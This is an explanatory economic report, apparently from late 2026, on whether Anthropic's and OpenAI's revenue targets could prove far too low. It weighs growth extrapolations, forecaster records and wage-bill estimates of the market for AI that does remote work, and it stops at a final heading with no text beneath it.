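# Transformative AI scenarios in which frontier labs' revenue targets prove far too low

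## What are the labs' revenue targets, and what would make them far too low?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general AI models. Training and running these models takes huge amounts of computing capacity, which the labs contract for years before they make the sales needed to pay for it. Anthropic alone has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, about half of which it expects to incur by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Investors who fund this want to know what revenue to expect, and a lab's revenue target is the amount it tells them to expect in a given future year.

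As of December 2026, the labs are targeting revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2028 to 2030. Few companies earn that much, but the targets would still look small if AI became transformative, meaning that it changed the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Employers around the world pay tens of trillions of dollars a year for human labour, and they could spend some of that money on AI instead if it could do much of the same work. How far revenue could exceed the targets depends partly on what AI comes to do and partly on whether the labs are paid for it.

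### The current targets

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and does not raise money on its own, so the relevant targets are Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Anthropic expects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. Reuters reported that range in August 2026, and it was still the company's internal forecast in November, according to *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026).

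OpenAI's target is two years further out, at about $350 billion in 2030. It comes from a July 2026 internal document that the Financial Times saw and reported on in September. *Anthropic年化营收预计突破千亿美元，OpenAI预计2030年营收达3500亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界, relays the details. In the same document, OpenAI forecast about $36 billion for 2026, so its plan calls for revenue to grow nearly tenfold in four years, or 77% a year. It also expected to spend about $278 billion more than it took in between 2026 and 2030, even if it met its revenue targets.

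Neither lab has published these numbers. Reporters obtained them from documents and unnamed sources, and Anthropic included no forecast in the filing for its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026. The targets also go out of date fast. Anthropic's revenue forecast for 2028 was $70 billion in late 2025, and the company had nearly tripled it by August 2026.

The figures for nearer years rose even more. Early in 2026 The Information reported that Anthropic had raised its forecast for that year by 20%, to as much as $18 billion, and expected $55 billion in 2027. Anthropic then took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and the third quarter alone almost matched what the company had expected for the whole year. OpenAI's revision was smaller. *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported the older figure in February, and the newer forecast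 of $350 billion is a quarter higher.

A target has already proved far too low once, within a single year, while most of the world's office work changed little. That is a reason not to treat every overshoot as a sign of transformative AI. It is also weak evidence about the next revision, which could be downward.

The highest forecast in circulation comes from analysts at Goldman Sachs, who expect Anthropic's revenue to pass $600 billion in 2030. Bloomberg put their figure at about $685 billion, with $586 billion of it from business customers. 凤凰网's *高盛预计Anthropic 2030年营收超6000亿美元，五年增长逾130倍* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times, gives the forecast for earlier years as $52 billion in 2026, $136 billion in 2027 and $442 billion in 2029. A constant growth rate from 2027 to 2029 would put 2028 revenue at about $245 billion, well above Anthropic's own range. Goldman helped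 to lead the share sale and gave these numbers to a prospective investor while the sale was under way, so it had a reason to forecast high. At the other extreme, Stanciuc cites the research firm New Constructs, which valued the whole company at as little as $144 billion.

| Company | Year | Expected revenue | Date of the forecast or report | Whose forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2028 | $70 billion | late 2025 | Anthropic |
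| Anthropic | 2028 | $190–200 billion | August 2026 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | 2030 | over $280 billion | February 2026 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | 2030 | about $350 billion | September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | 2030 | over $600 billion (about $685 billion per Bloomberg) | November 2026 | Goldman Sachs |

### What the labs earn now

Anthropic's latest run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, is about $81 billion as of 31 October 2026. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds one month of subscription fees times 12, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). Usage brought in 79% of revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. If October had the same mix, the $81 billion corresponds to about $4.9 billion of usage fees in four weeks and $1.4 billion of subscription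 fees in a month. One busy month changes the run-rate a lot because the formula multiplies it by 12 or 13.

Booked revenue is what a company records in its accounts for a past period. Anthropic booked $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.382 billion a year earlier. Four such quarters would total $67.8 billion, about $13 billion less than the run-rate. Most of the gap is due to growth. By Ehsan's calculation, the run-rate was about $71 billion at the end of September and rose 14% in October, which the third-quarter accounts do not cover.

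Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Quarterly growth has begun to slow, from 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026 to 47% between the second and third. Anthropic warns in its filing that run-rate growth will slow further, possibly sharply. No outside party has verified the run-rate, and Sacra notes that 5% to 7% of revenue came from customers who were breaking Anthropic's rules and whom it may cut off.

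OpenAI's revenue run-rate was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the figure had hardly moved in two months and was about 20% below the company's internal expectations. In October, OpenAI still expected to end the year at $70 billion or more, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The reports attribute much of the shortfall to a cool reception for GPT-6.2.

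Two flat months are weak evidence about revenue in 2030, especially after OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly half in the third quarter. But they do show how little slack the plan has. It requires growth of 77% a year, or almost 5% a month, for four years, so a lab whose revenue is flat for two months has to grow even faster later to meet its target.

The two run-rates also aren't quite the same measure. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates its run-rate. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes a method close to Anthropic's, which combines income from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, but it doesn't give the exact windows and multipliers.

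Revenue figures also differ in how they count sales through partners. Many customers buy Claude from the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keep a fee. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20. A lab that counts gross books $100 of revenue and $20 of expense, while one that counts net books $80 of revenue, and the profit is the same. FutureSearch's *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026) explains from the filing that Anthropic counts gross and that such sales made up 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) had earlier objected that counting gross inflates Anthropic's headline figures relative to those of companies that count net.

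How much gross counting inflates Anthropic's figures is less clear. FutureSearch estimated that a forced switch to net counting would have cut the run-rate by 20% to 40%, from $81 billion to between $49 billion and $65 billion. A 40% cut is hard to believe. If fees come only out of the 48% of sales made through cloud companies, those companies would have to keep more than 80 cents of every dollar spent there, and even a 20% cut would require them to keep about 42 cents. A smaller correction seems more likely, and Anthropic probably earns more than OpenAI however revenue is counted. By 虎嗅网's figures, Anthropic's booked third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, which implies that OpenAI booked about $10 billion.

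Added together, with these differences ignored, the two run-rates come to about $131 billion a year.

### Three scenarios

In one scenario, AI systems can do nearly all remote work, meaning work that a person can do entirely through a computer and an internet connection, such as programming, bookkeeping, customer support and much of law and design. They do it at least as well as people, and for less than the wage. Employers would then compare salaries with AI bills, so the total wages paid for this work each year are a natural starting point for estimating the size of the market. The labs would collect only part of the value as revenue. Economists call this general problem value capture, and the part the labs collect is their capture share. If AI took over work that now costs $10 trillion a year in wages, and the labs collected a tenth of that, they would earn $1 trillion a year. Even once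 AI systems can do the work, the labs would earn this revenue only with diffusion, the spread of the technology into actual use, which can take years.

*Explosive growth.* In this scenario the whole economy speeds up. Explosive growth is usually defined as world output growing by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. At 30%, an economy doubles in a little over two and a half years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. The argument for it is that output depends on workers, whose number grows slowly however rich a society becomes. If AI and robots could stand in for workers, a society could spend its output on building more of them, which would produce still more output. The labs' customers would then have more to spend. One percent of world output is now about $1.2 trillion, and after five years of 30% growth it would be about $4.5 trillion.

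An *intelligence explosion* is rapidly accelerating AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. Better systems do the research faster, which yields better systems sooner. It is defined without reference to wages or output, and it could begin inside one company's data centres. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 Anthropic told investors it might soon meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models. Such acceleration would become an intelligence explosion only if it fed on itself, and it may instead fade as the easy improvements run out.

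AI taking over remote work, an intelligence explosion and explosive economic growth could each happen alone, though people often discuss them as a single event and each could help cause the others. AI could take over remote work through years of steady improvement, without an intelligence explosion. World output might then rise only modestly, because building, transport and nursing would still need physical labour, and a shortage of workers there would limit the rest of the economy. An intelligence explosion requires AI to automate only AI research, which is a tiny share of remote work. A lab might keep the resulting models for its own use or lack the chips to serve them to customers, and in either case its revenue would lag. Explosive growth could leave the labs with ordinary incomes if competition pushed the price of AI down to its cost and the gains went to customers or to the owners of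 land, energy and factories. The labs could also earn a great deal from remote work long before world growth noticeably increased.

### A test for "far too low"

The round figures below are for 2026 and give a sense of scale. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. The world wage bill is the roughest figure, because it assumes that about half of world output goes to labour, including the estimated labour income of the self-employed.

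| Yardstick | Size per year | Today's combined run-rate ($131 billion) as a share | $1 trillion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US GDP | about $31 trillion | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| World GDP | about $120 trillion | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| World wage bill | about $60 trillion | 0.2% | 1.7% |

Anthropic itself has estimated its potential market at $30 trillion, nearly the size of the US economy.

The labs' revenue targets could reasonably be called far too low if the frontier labs together book more than $1 trillion of revenue in 2030, nearly eight times their present combined run-rate. This figure counts customers' payments to the labs but excludes the sales of chipmakers and data-centre owners, since much of what they earn is money the labs have already received and spent.

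The line is closer to the existing targets than it looks. Anthropic has no known target for 2030, but if its 2028 target of $195 billion (the middle of its range) grew for two more years at 55%, the rate Goldman's analysts expect from 2029 to 2030, it would reach about $470 billion. Adding OpenAI's $350 billion target brings the total to roughly $820 billion. With Goldman's $685 billion forecast for Anthropic instead, the total is more than $1 trillion. The bank bases that forecast on businesses buying Claude and related tools, and the reported figures don't include an intelligence explosion.

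One trillion dollars is therefore the bottom of the range. If revenue were just above that, AI would have sold better than the labs planned, but very fast, otherwise ordinary growth could explain it. At $2 trillion, revenue would be more than double the labs' extended targets, which would clearly have been far too low. The transformative scenarios imply revenue of at least that much, and some forecasters already expect several trillion.

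The test also has to use booked revenue for the full year rather than run-rate. Anthropic said its run-rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2026). It had booked about half that much during the year. A lab growing that fast could announce a trillion-dollar run-rate in December 2030 after booking only about $500 billion that year.

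## Who forecasts trillions in revenue, and does present growth support them?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund called Situational Awareness, told investors on 24 November 2026 that the frontier labs' combined run-rate would pass $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also forecast trillions of dollars of AI revenue before 2030. Both expect AI to improve a great deal first. A simpler argument for such numbers, which requires no view about the technology, is that the growth of the last few years will continue.

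### The growth record

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines the run-rates of OpenAI and Anthropic because some of Anthropic's growth came from catching up with OpenAI. The total rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $105 billion in August 2026. The last row of the table extends this record to the end of October, using $81 billion for Anthropic and $50 billion for OpenAI, whose run-rate hardly changed between September and November.

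| Period | Combined run-rate | Growth, as a yearly pace | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3.1 times | 7 months |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.6 times | 5 months |
| January to March 2026 | $30 billion to $55 billion | 11 times | 3 months |
| April to July 2026 | $55 billion to $105 billion | 7 times | 4 months |
| August to October 2026 | $105 billion to $131 billion | 2.4 times | 9 months |

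Technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely more than double it in a year, but these two have more than doubled their combined revenue every year since 2023. Their growth also sped up as they got bigger, whereas growth usually slows with size.

Growth has slowed a lot since August. The latest pace is lower than that of any full year in the table, though three months is a short time and the starting figure is uncertain because it relies on press reports for Anthropic's $65 billion at the end of July. If the true number was $60 billion, the yearly pace since then would be 2.9 times rather than 2.4.

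Anthropic's accounts show the slowdown too, and price cuts explain little of it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices and contract discounts took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue. Without those reductions, revenue would have grown by 52% over the quarter instead of 47%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share-sale filing, Mowshowitz (2026) expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, and October's 14% rise in the run-rate fits that forecast.

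### Continuing the curve

If revenue multiplies by the same factor every year, the time it takes to reach a target is

years needed = ln(target / current) / ln(yearly growth factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula counts how many times the current figure has to be multiplied by the growth factor. For a 27-fold rise at three times a year, it gives ln(27) / ln(3) = 3 years.

You and Bye used this reasoning to calculate when the two labs' revenue would equal world output. Revenue of $105 billion would have to rise 1,143-fold to reach $120 trillion, which would take ln(1,143) / ln(3) = 7.04 / 1.10 = 6.4 years if it tripled every year. They got about six years because they rounded the growth rate to tenfold every two years. They call the extrapolation very naive and don't offer it as a forecast.

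In late 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did a similar calculation of when annual revenue would reach $100 trillion if it started at $20 billion and grew 4.1-fold each year. The answer is ln(5,000) / ln(4.1) = 8.52 / 1.41 = 6.0 years, or around the end of 2031. The group gives this extrapolation some weight but bases its main forecasts on what AI systems can do.

The result of these calculations depends far more on the growth factor than on the starting figure. The labs' combined run-rate at the end of 2025 was in fact closer to $30 billion than to $20 billion, but correcting this makes the AI Futures Project's date only three or four months earlier. If revenue doubles each year instead of growing 4.1 times, the same calculation gives 12 years instead of six.

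The next table starts from $131 billion at the end of October 2026 and holds the world economy at its present size.

| Yearly growth | Run-rate reaches $1 trillion | Run-rate reaches $120 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | November 2031 | 2043 |
| 2 times | October 2029 | 2036 |
| 3 times | September 2028 | 2033 |
| 4.1 times | April 2028 | 2031 |

The right-hand column is a poor guide to future revenue. Anthropic's booked revenue grew more than tenfold a year from 2023 to 2025, and at that pace the company would book about $600 trillion in 2030, five times the world's current annual output. Extrapolating any fast-growing business far enough gives an absurd result, so the result isn't evidence that the business is special. Past growth also doesn't explain why growth would continue. Someone who expects AI revenue to approach the size of the world economy has to argue separately that AI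 will be able to do most of the world's work.

The nearer targets need less extreme growth. The labs' targets would count as far too low if they booked $1 trillion in 2030, which would require revenue to grow by about 74% a year from now on. That is slower than in any period in the growth record, and slightly slower than in OpenAI's own plan. To book $2 trillion in 2030, revenue would have to multiply by 2.1 each year, a little below the pace of the last three months. Present growth is therefore enough to reach the low trillions by 2030 if it lasts another three to four years. Growth this fast has so far lasted about three years, mostly at revenues that were a small fraction of today's.

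### Aschenbrenner's trillion by the end of 2027

Aschenbrenner's forecast leaves much less time. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), an article from Tencent's technology desk, describes the 167-page letter in detail. The $1 trillion is the combined run-rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and the other frontier labs. Revenue would have to grow 7.6-fold, or 15.6% every month, to get there from $131 billion in the 14 months between the end of October 2026 and the end of December 2027.

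Counting the other labs' revenue slightly lowers the required growth. If they earn a combined $18 billion a year, the starting point rises to $149 billion and the required growth is 14.6% a month. Most of that $18 billion would have to be Google's, since You and Bye found that every other company that mainly develops models had revenue below $1 billion a year.

Anthropic has grown faster than this for part of 2026. These are its average monthly growth rates, worked out from the run-rates that the company announced or that reporters obtained:

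| Period in 2026 | Anthropic's run-rate | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to early April | $9 billion to $30 billion | 46% |
| Early April to end of July | $30 billion to $65 billion | 22% |
| August and September | $65 billion to $71 billion | 4.5% |
| October | $71 billion to $81 billion | 14% |

OpenAI's annualized revenue run rate tripled in the year to August 2026, from $13 billion to over $40 billion, or about 10% a month. It did not grow in October and November.

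If Anthropic kept growing at October's rate of 14% a month for all 14 months, its run-rate would be about $510 billion at the end of 2027. OpenAI and the others would have to supply the remaining $490 billion of Aschenbrenner's trillion, and OpenAI would have to grow almost tenfold to do so alone. If Anthropic instead grew at 7.6% a month, its average since the end of July, its run-rate would reach about $226 billion. That is less than a quarter of the trillion but already more than the $190 billion to $200 billion Anthropic expects to earn in 2028, so its target could prove too low even if Aschenbrenner's forecast is far too high.

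Aschenbrenner's $1 trillion forecast relies on AI progress accelerating rather than on the recent revenue trend continuing. The letter argues that AI systems now speed up the research that improves them, so 2027 could see roughly three years of progress at the 2024 rate. If that happened, the past few months would be a poor guide to next year's revenue. Without some such acceleration, the forecast looks very unlikely, because the two labs together would have to return to their growth rate of early and mid-2026 and sustain it from a base several times larger.

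The fund also has a financial stake in the forecast. Anthropic was its largest investment in an unlisted company as of the third quarter, and it has bet on makers of memory chips and suppliers of power and computing capacity. The fund lost 65% of its value that quarter, after a 67% fall within a month forced it to sell positions quickly. The loss is weak evidence about whether the revenue forecast is right, since a fund can misjudge timing and borrowing but still be right about the technology. But a manager who has just lost that much has an obvious motive to tell investors that the payoff is close.

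Aschenbrenner had already forecast AI revenue in the June 2024 essay that gave the fund its name. He noted that OpenAI's revenue run-rate was doubling about every six months and expected it to reach roughly $10 billion by late 2024 or early 2025. At the start of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together were at only $6.5 billion. OpenAI was at $13 billion by August, so it passed $10 billion some months late. Doubling every six months is fourfold growth a year, while Epoch AI measured OpenAI's actual growth from the end of 2023 to August 2025 at 3.2-fold a year.

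Aschenbrenner also thought it plausible that a company like Google or Microsoft would reach a $100 billion run-rate from AI by about 2026. At the time, that was about 30 times what the two leading labs earned. The two labs passed $100 billion together in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic alone was at $81 billion by the end of October, so he had the scale roughly right but was early. Two forecasts are too few to show skill, and the new one relies on growth of 5.7 times a year, well above the fourfold growth that proved too optimistic for OpenAI last time.

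### Will growth level off?

Sales of a new product usually follow an S-curve. They start slowly, climb steeply while the product spreads, and flatten once most of the likely customers have it. The steep part looks much like exponential growth while it is happening, so a good fit to past revenue can't show how far away the flat part is.

Sceptics have a strong initial case from history. Epoch AI found seven US companies in the past half-century that grew from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual sales within ten years, The Decoder reported. The fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years, or about 39% growth a year. At that rate the labs would not reach a $1 trillion run-rate until early 2033.

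The same comparison also shows how quickly AI revenue growth has exceeded precedent. Epoch AI made it to assess OpenAI's old plan to grow from $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion by 2028 or 2029, which already looked unprecedented. Anthropic booked less than $5 billion in 2025, and if Goldman's analysts are right about 2027, it will have passed both $10 billion and $100 billion within two years. A rule that failed this badly on the way to $100 billion deserves less trust on the way to $1 trillion, though the larger scale does help the sceptics. A company with $100 billion in sales can still grow by taking a small share of other firms' budgets, but at $1 trillion, the world's businesses and consumers would be spending nearly 1% of world output on AI.

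You and Bye describe how a normal slowdown would go. Yearly growth would drop from threefold to twofold, then to 50%, and finally to the 20% to 30% of today's technology giants. One more year of tripling before such a slowdown would make the difference between missing the labs' revenue targets and far exceeding them. If the labs triple their revenue once more, double it the year after, grow by 50% in the third year and then settle at 25%, the run-rate goes from $131 billion to $393 billion, then $786 billion, then about $1.2 trillion. The labs then book about $1.4 trillion in 2030. If the tripling is already over and the next year brings a doubling, the run-rate goes to $262 billion, $393 billion and $491 billion. Revenue in 2030 is then about $570 billion, well short of what the labs and their backers are hoping for.

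Whether such a year is coming depends on why revenue grew so fast in 2026. One explanation is a one-off jump in demand for the labs' coding agents, programs that write and test software with little supervision. These became good enough for serious work around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and software companies rushed to buy them. OpenAI's revenue jumped similarly after ChatGPT came out, from about $28 million in 2022 to a rate of $1 billion a year during 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's revenue grew at a rate of 13.8 times a year between March and December 2023, followed by the long stretch at 3.2 times. On this view, coding agents caused a second temporary jump, and growth has been starting to return to a lower rate since August.

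The usual reply is that AI revenue is a series of overlapping S-curves. Each time models cross a threshold of ability, they become useful to a new group of customers, and a new curve begins before the last one flattens. Chatbots were one such step and coding agents another. The next might be agents that can run large projects alone, or that do office work outside programming as well as they now write code. Few products keep improving this way after they first succeed, so precedents from other industries may not apply. But there have been only two clear steps so far, and it is easy to read too much into two. The slowdown after ChatGPT is better evidence for continued fast growth, since growth settled at about threefold a year rather than at the pace of a mature company.

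You and Bye frame the disagreement as one about whether growth comes from progress, meaning better models, or from diffusion, the spread of existing models. Growth from progress can continue for as long as models keep improving, while growth from diffusion fades after a few years. The two are hard to tell apart in Anthropic's customer numbers. Ehsan reported that the number of customers paying at least $100,000 rose from over 950 to over 11,900 in the year to September 2026, a 12.5-fold increase. Quarterly revenue rose 12.3-fold over the same year. This looks like diffusion, because revenue grew in step with the number of large customers. But many of those customers probably signed up or spent more because the coding agents had improved, in which case progress led to the diffusion.

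The launch of GPT-6.2 suggests that a new model does not always speed up revenue growth. Landymore reports that, according to insiders, OpenAI's customers had not increased their spending. This may be partly because the money went to Anthropic, whose run-rate rose by $10 billion in October. But OpenAI told Forlini that its run-rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter, so the weakness may be mostly among its other customers or may have started suddenly.

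Diffusion alone could still greatly increase the industry's revenue. You and Bye argue that if the two labs' combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027, with models still improving until then, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if all technical progress then stops. To pass $300 billion in time, revenue needs to grow 8.6% a month from the end of October. It has grown about 7.7% a month since the end of July, and at that rate it would reach roughly $275 billion by August 2027. Even if revenue passes $300 billion in time, the industry might not reach a trillion dollars until well after 2030.

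### What forecasters expected

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI revenue. At the end of 2024, AI Digest asked forecasters to predict several measures of AI progress a year ahead, including the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they were about right on benchmark scores but underestimated revenue growth. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the survey was meant partly to track whether the world was heading towards something like *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities.

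Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting on the blog Planned Obsolescence, took part and later published the score. Cotra had predicted $17 billion for December 2025, and the survey's organisers put the actual figure at $30.5 billion. The organisers had told forecasters that revenue at the end of 2024 was about $4.5 billion, and Cotra multiplied that by almost four. A friend who looked into it thought the real figure was $6.4 billion, close to Epoch AI's $6.5 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. Multiplying $6.4 billion by the same factor gives $24 billion. So about half of Cotra's error came from the low 2024 figure, and the other half from expecting revenue to grow 3.8-fold when it grew 4.8-fold.

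Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, came much closer. Thirteen of them answered a version of the question, *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), and their estimate of $29.9 billion was within 2% of the outcome. But the question stayed open until the end of 2025, so they could have revised their answers as the labs' revenue became known.

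For December 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the same three companies was $110 billion, with a 60% chance of a figure between $60 billion and $300 billion. By the end of October, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at $131 billion, above the median but well within the range. People in the industry were further off. More than 300 founders, investors and others at an AI conference gave a median guess of $30 billion for OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2026, according to *Cerebral valley conference ai anonymous survey*. A month before that date, OpenAI's annualised revenue was already about $50 billion. The journalist Timothy B. Lee came closer in *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, giving an 80% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would meet their revenue goals for the year. Anthropic passed its goal well before the end of September.

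These misses are a reason to distrust cautious forecasts, but a weaker one than their number suggests. Nearly all the guesses for 2026 were made before the rush to buy coding agents, so that one surprise may explain most of the misses. The most recent error was an overestimate. OpenAI's planners, who had far better data than any outside forecaster, had counted on a run-rate of roughly $62 billion by the end of November, about a quarter more than the company reached.

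## How large is the market if AI can do all remote work?

A revenue trend can't show how much customers can spend. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) quotes the technology analyst Ben Bajarin, who says businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on enterprise software. Lab revenue of $1 trillion would equal about two thirds of that. People who expect trillions usually compare AI with wages instead, and the world wage bill is about 40 times this software spending.

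### From wages to revenue

The calculation multiplies five quantities:

revenue = wage bill × share of work AI can do × share actually handed over × AI's price relative to the human wage × the seller's market share

Suppose a country pays $1 trillion a year in wages, AI can do 40% of the work, and employers give AI half of that work. AI then does work that used to cost $200 billion. If AI's price is a quarter of what people were paid before it arrived, customers pay $50 billion, and a seller with half the market receives $25 billion. Wages for the same work may fall once people have to compete with AI, and a quarter of the lower wage would bring in less.

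Dario Amodei made a calculation of this kind in a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. The passage is about how concentrated wealth could become if AI amounted to a "country of geniuses". Amodei imagines AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps the firms that build applications on AI models earning about $3 trillion a year. The footnote puts the value of all labour at $60 trillion a year and considers a company that supplies labour at 20% of the human cost and has 25% of the market:

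$60 trillion × 0.20 × 0.25 = $3 trillion

The footnote doesn't account for the share of work AI can do, so the $60 trillion includes the pay of farmers, builders, nurses and drivers. It also doesn't account for the share employers would hand over to AI, though the 25% could represent that instead of one company's market share. A company would earn $3 trillion if AI did all the world's work and it had a quarter of the market, and its competitors would earn another $9 trillion. It would also earn $3 trillion if employers handed over only a quarter of their work and it had the whole market. That would be the entire industry's revenue, but AI would have to do far less of the work.

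Amodei's main text lists several kinds of company, which fits better if the $3 trillion is a total for the industry. If so, the figure is surprisingly modest. Listed technology companies already take in about $7 trillion a year, so AI able to do most of what people do would add less than half that amount.

### How much work is remote?

AI systems without capable robots can't lay bricks or lift patients, so the relevant part of the wage bill is the pay for remote work. The best-known estimate of its size comes from the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman, who studied in 2020 how many Americans could work from home during the pandemic. As Matthew Barnett describes in an analysis for Epoch AI, they took nearly 1,000 occupations from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, and used its surveys of working conditions to rule out those that people can't do at home, such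 as jobs that involve using email less than once a month, dealing with violent people every week or working outdoors every day. The remaining occupations made up 37% of US jobs and, because they pay better than average, about 46% of US wages.

Barnett classified tasks rather than occupations to find out which work AI agents might soon take over. The tasks and their descriptions came from O*NET. Barnett had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, label each task as remote or in-person, then checked a small random sample by hand. GPT-4o labeled about 34% of the tasks as remote.

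The studies disagree a lot about entire jobs, even though their two percentages look similar. In Barnett's data, the top five tasks are all remote in only about 13% of occupations, and the top three are all remote in only 18%. Dingel and Neiman's 37% is two to three times as high. Some of the gap may arise because they counted jobs while Barnett counted occupations, some of which employ far more people than others. Barnett attributes the gap to a change in people's standards during the pandemic. For example, doctors began to see patients by video, which may have made the care worse. A job that people can do from home in an emergency may still include important tasks that they normally do better in person.

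Remote tasks are also concentrated in certain occupations. All five top tasks are remote in 13% of occupations, compared with about 0.5% (0.34 to the fifth power) if remote tasks were scattered at random. Even so, most remote tasks seem to belong to jobs that also include in-person work. If every occupation had the same number of tasks, the 13% that look fully remote could contain at most 13 of the 34 percentage points. At least 21 points, or about 60% of all remote tasks, would then be in mixed jobs.

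This makes the wage bill a weaker guide to what employers would pay. A hospital that uses AI for a nurse's paperwork still has to employ the nurse. It gets money from the time saved only if it then needs fewer nurses or can treat more patients.

The share could also be higher. Roughly a third of US workers switched to remote work in 2020, and the economy shrank less than many economists had predicted. One explanation Barnett considers is that people could do much more of their work remotely but choose to work in person because it makes them slightly more productive. If so, AI might be able to do much of the work now done in offices.

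These figures are all for the United States, and the remote share of wages worldwide is almost certainly lower. In poorer countries, a larger share of workers are farmers, builders, factory workers and street traders, and fewer work at desks. The difference is smaller for wages than for jobs, because rich countries pay most of the world's wages. If rich countries pay 60% of the total, 46% of their wages are for remote work, and the remote share elsewhere is 20%, then the world's share is 0.6 × 46% + 0.4 × 20%, or about 36%. The 20% is only a guess, and the 46% relies on the looser standards of 2020. A third of the world wage bill, or $20 trillion a year, is a reasonable round figure but may be too high.

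The next table repeats Amodei's calculation with different amounts of work. The company still charges 20% of the wage and has 25% of the market.

| Work that AI can do | Wage bill | The company's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| All labour | $60 trillion | $3 trillion |
| 46% (Dingel and Neiman's share of US wages) | $27.6 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| 34% (Barnett's share of US tasks) | $20.4 trillion | $1 trillion |
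| 13% (occupations whose top five tasks are all remote) | $7.8 trillion | $390 billion |

Counting only remote work cuts Amodei's $3 trillion by a half to two thirds. The lowest resulting estimate is still about twice what Anthropic expects to earn in 2028, but it assumes that employers give AI all the work it counts.

### How much do employers hand over?

Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, but that these customers still spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter of 2026.

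Running the formula backwards gives a rough estimate of the share of remote work AI already does. If AI costs 20% of the wage, the labs' combined run-rate of $131 billion pays for work that would cost $655 billion if people did it, or 3.3% of the $20 trillion remote wage bill. The real share could be higher if AI is already much cheaper than that, or lower because a lot of the revenue comes from people asking chatbots questions they would never have paid a person to answer.

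At the same price and with no growth in demand, employers would have to shift 25% of remote work to AI for its sellers to take in $1 trillion a year, and 50% for $2 trillion. The first figure is about eight times the present estimate.

Anthropic's economists have published scenarios in which this happens quickly. In the most extreme one, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work by 2030, mostly by replacing workers, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). That is about the same share as Barnett's figure for all remote work. White-collar employment falls by more than 20%, and unemployment reaches nearly 12%. If the scenario applies to the United States, where wages total roughly $19 trillion a year, a third of the work is worth about $6 trillion. If AI companies charged 20% of the wage, American customers alone would pay them about $1.2 trillion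 a year. The economists don't present any of their scenarios as inevitable.

The same scenario shows a limit of the wage method. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, but the economy is 32% larger, so total pay hardly changes, going from 60% to 59% of the economy's original income (45% × 1.32). Employers as a group would therefore pay for AI mostly out of extra output rather than lower total wages. This means the wage bill is better understood as a measure of what the work is worth to employers than as a fixed sum that moves from workers to labs.

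### What if cheaper work increases demand?

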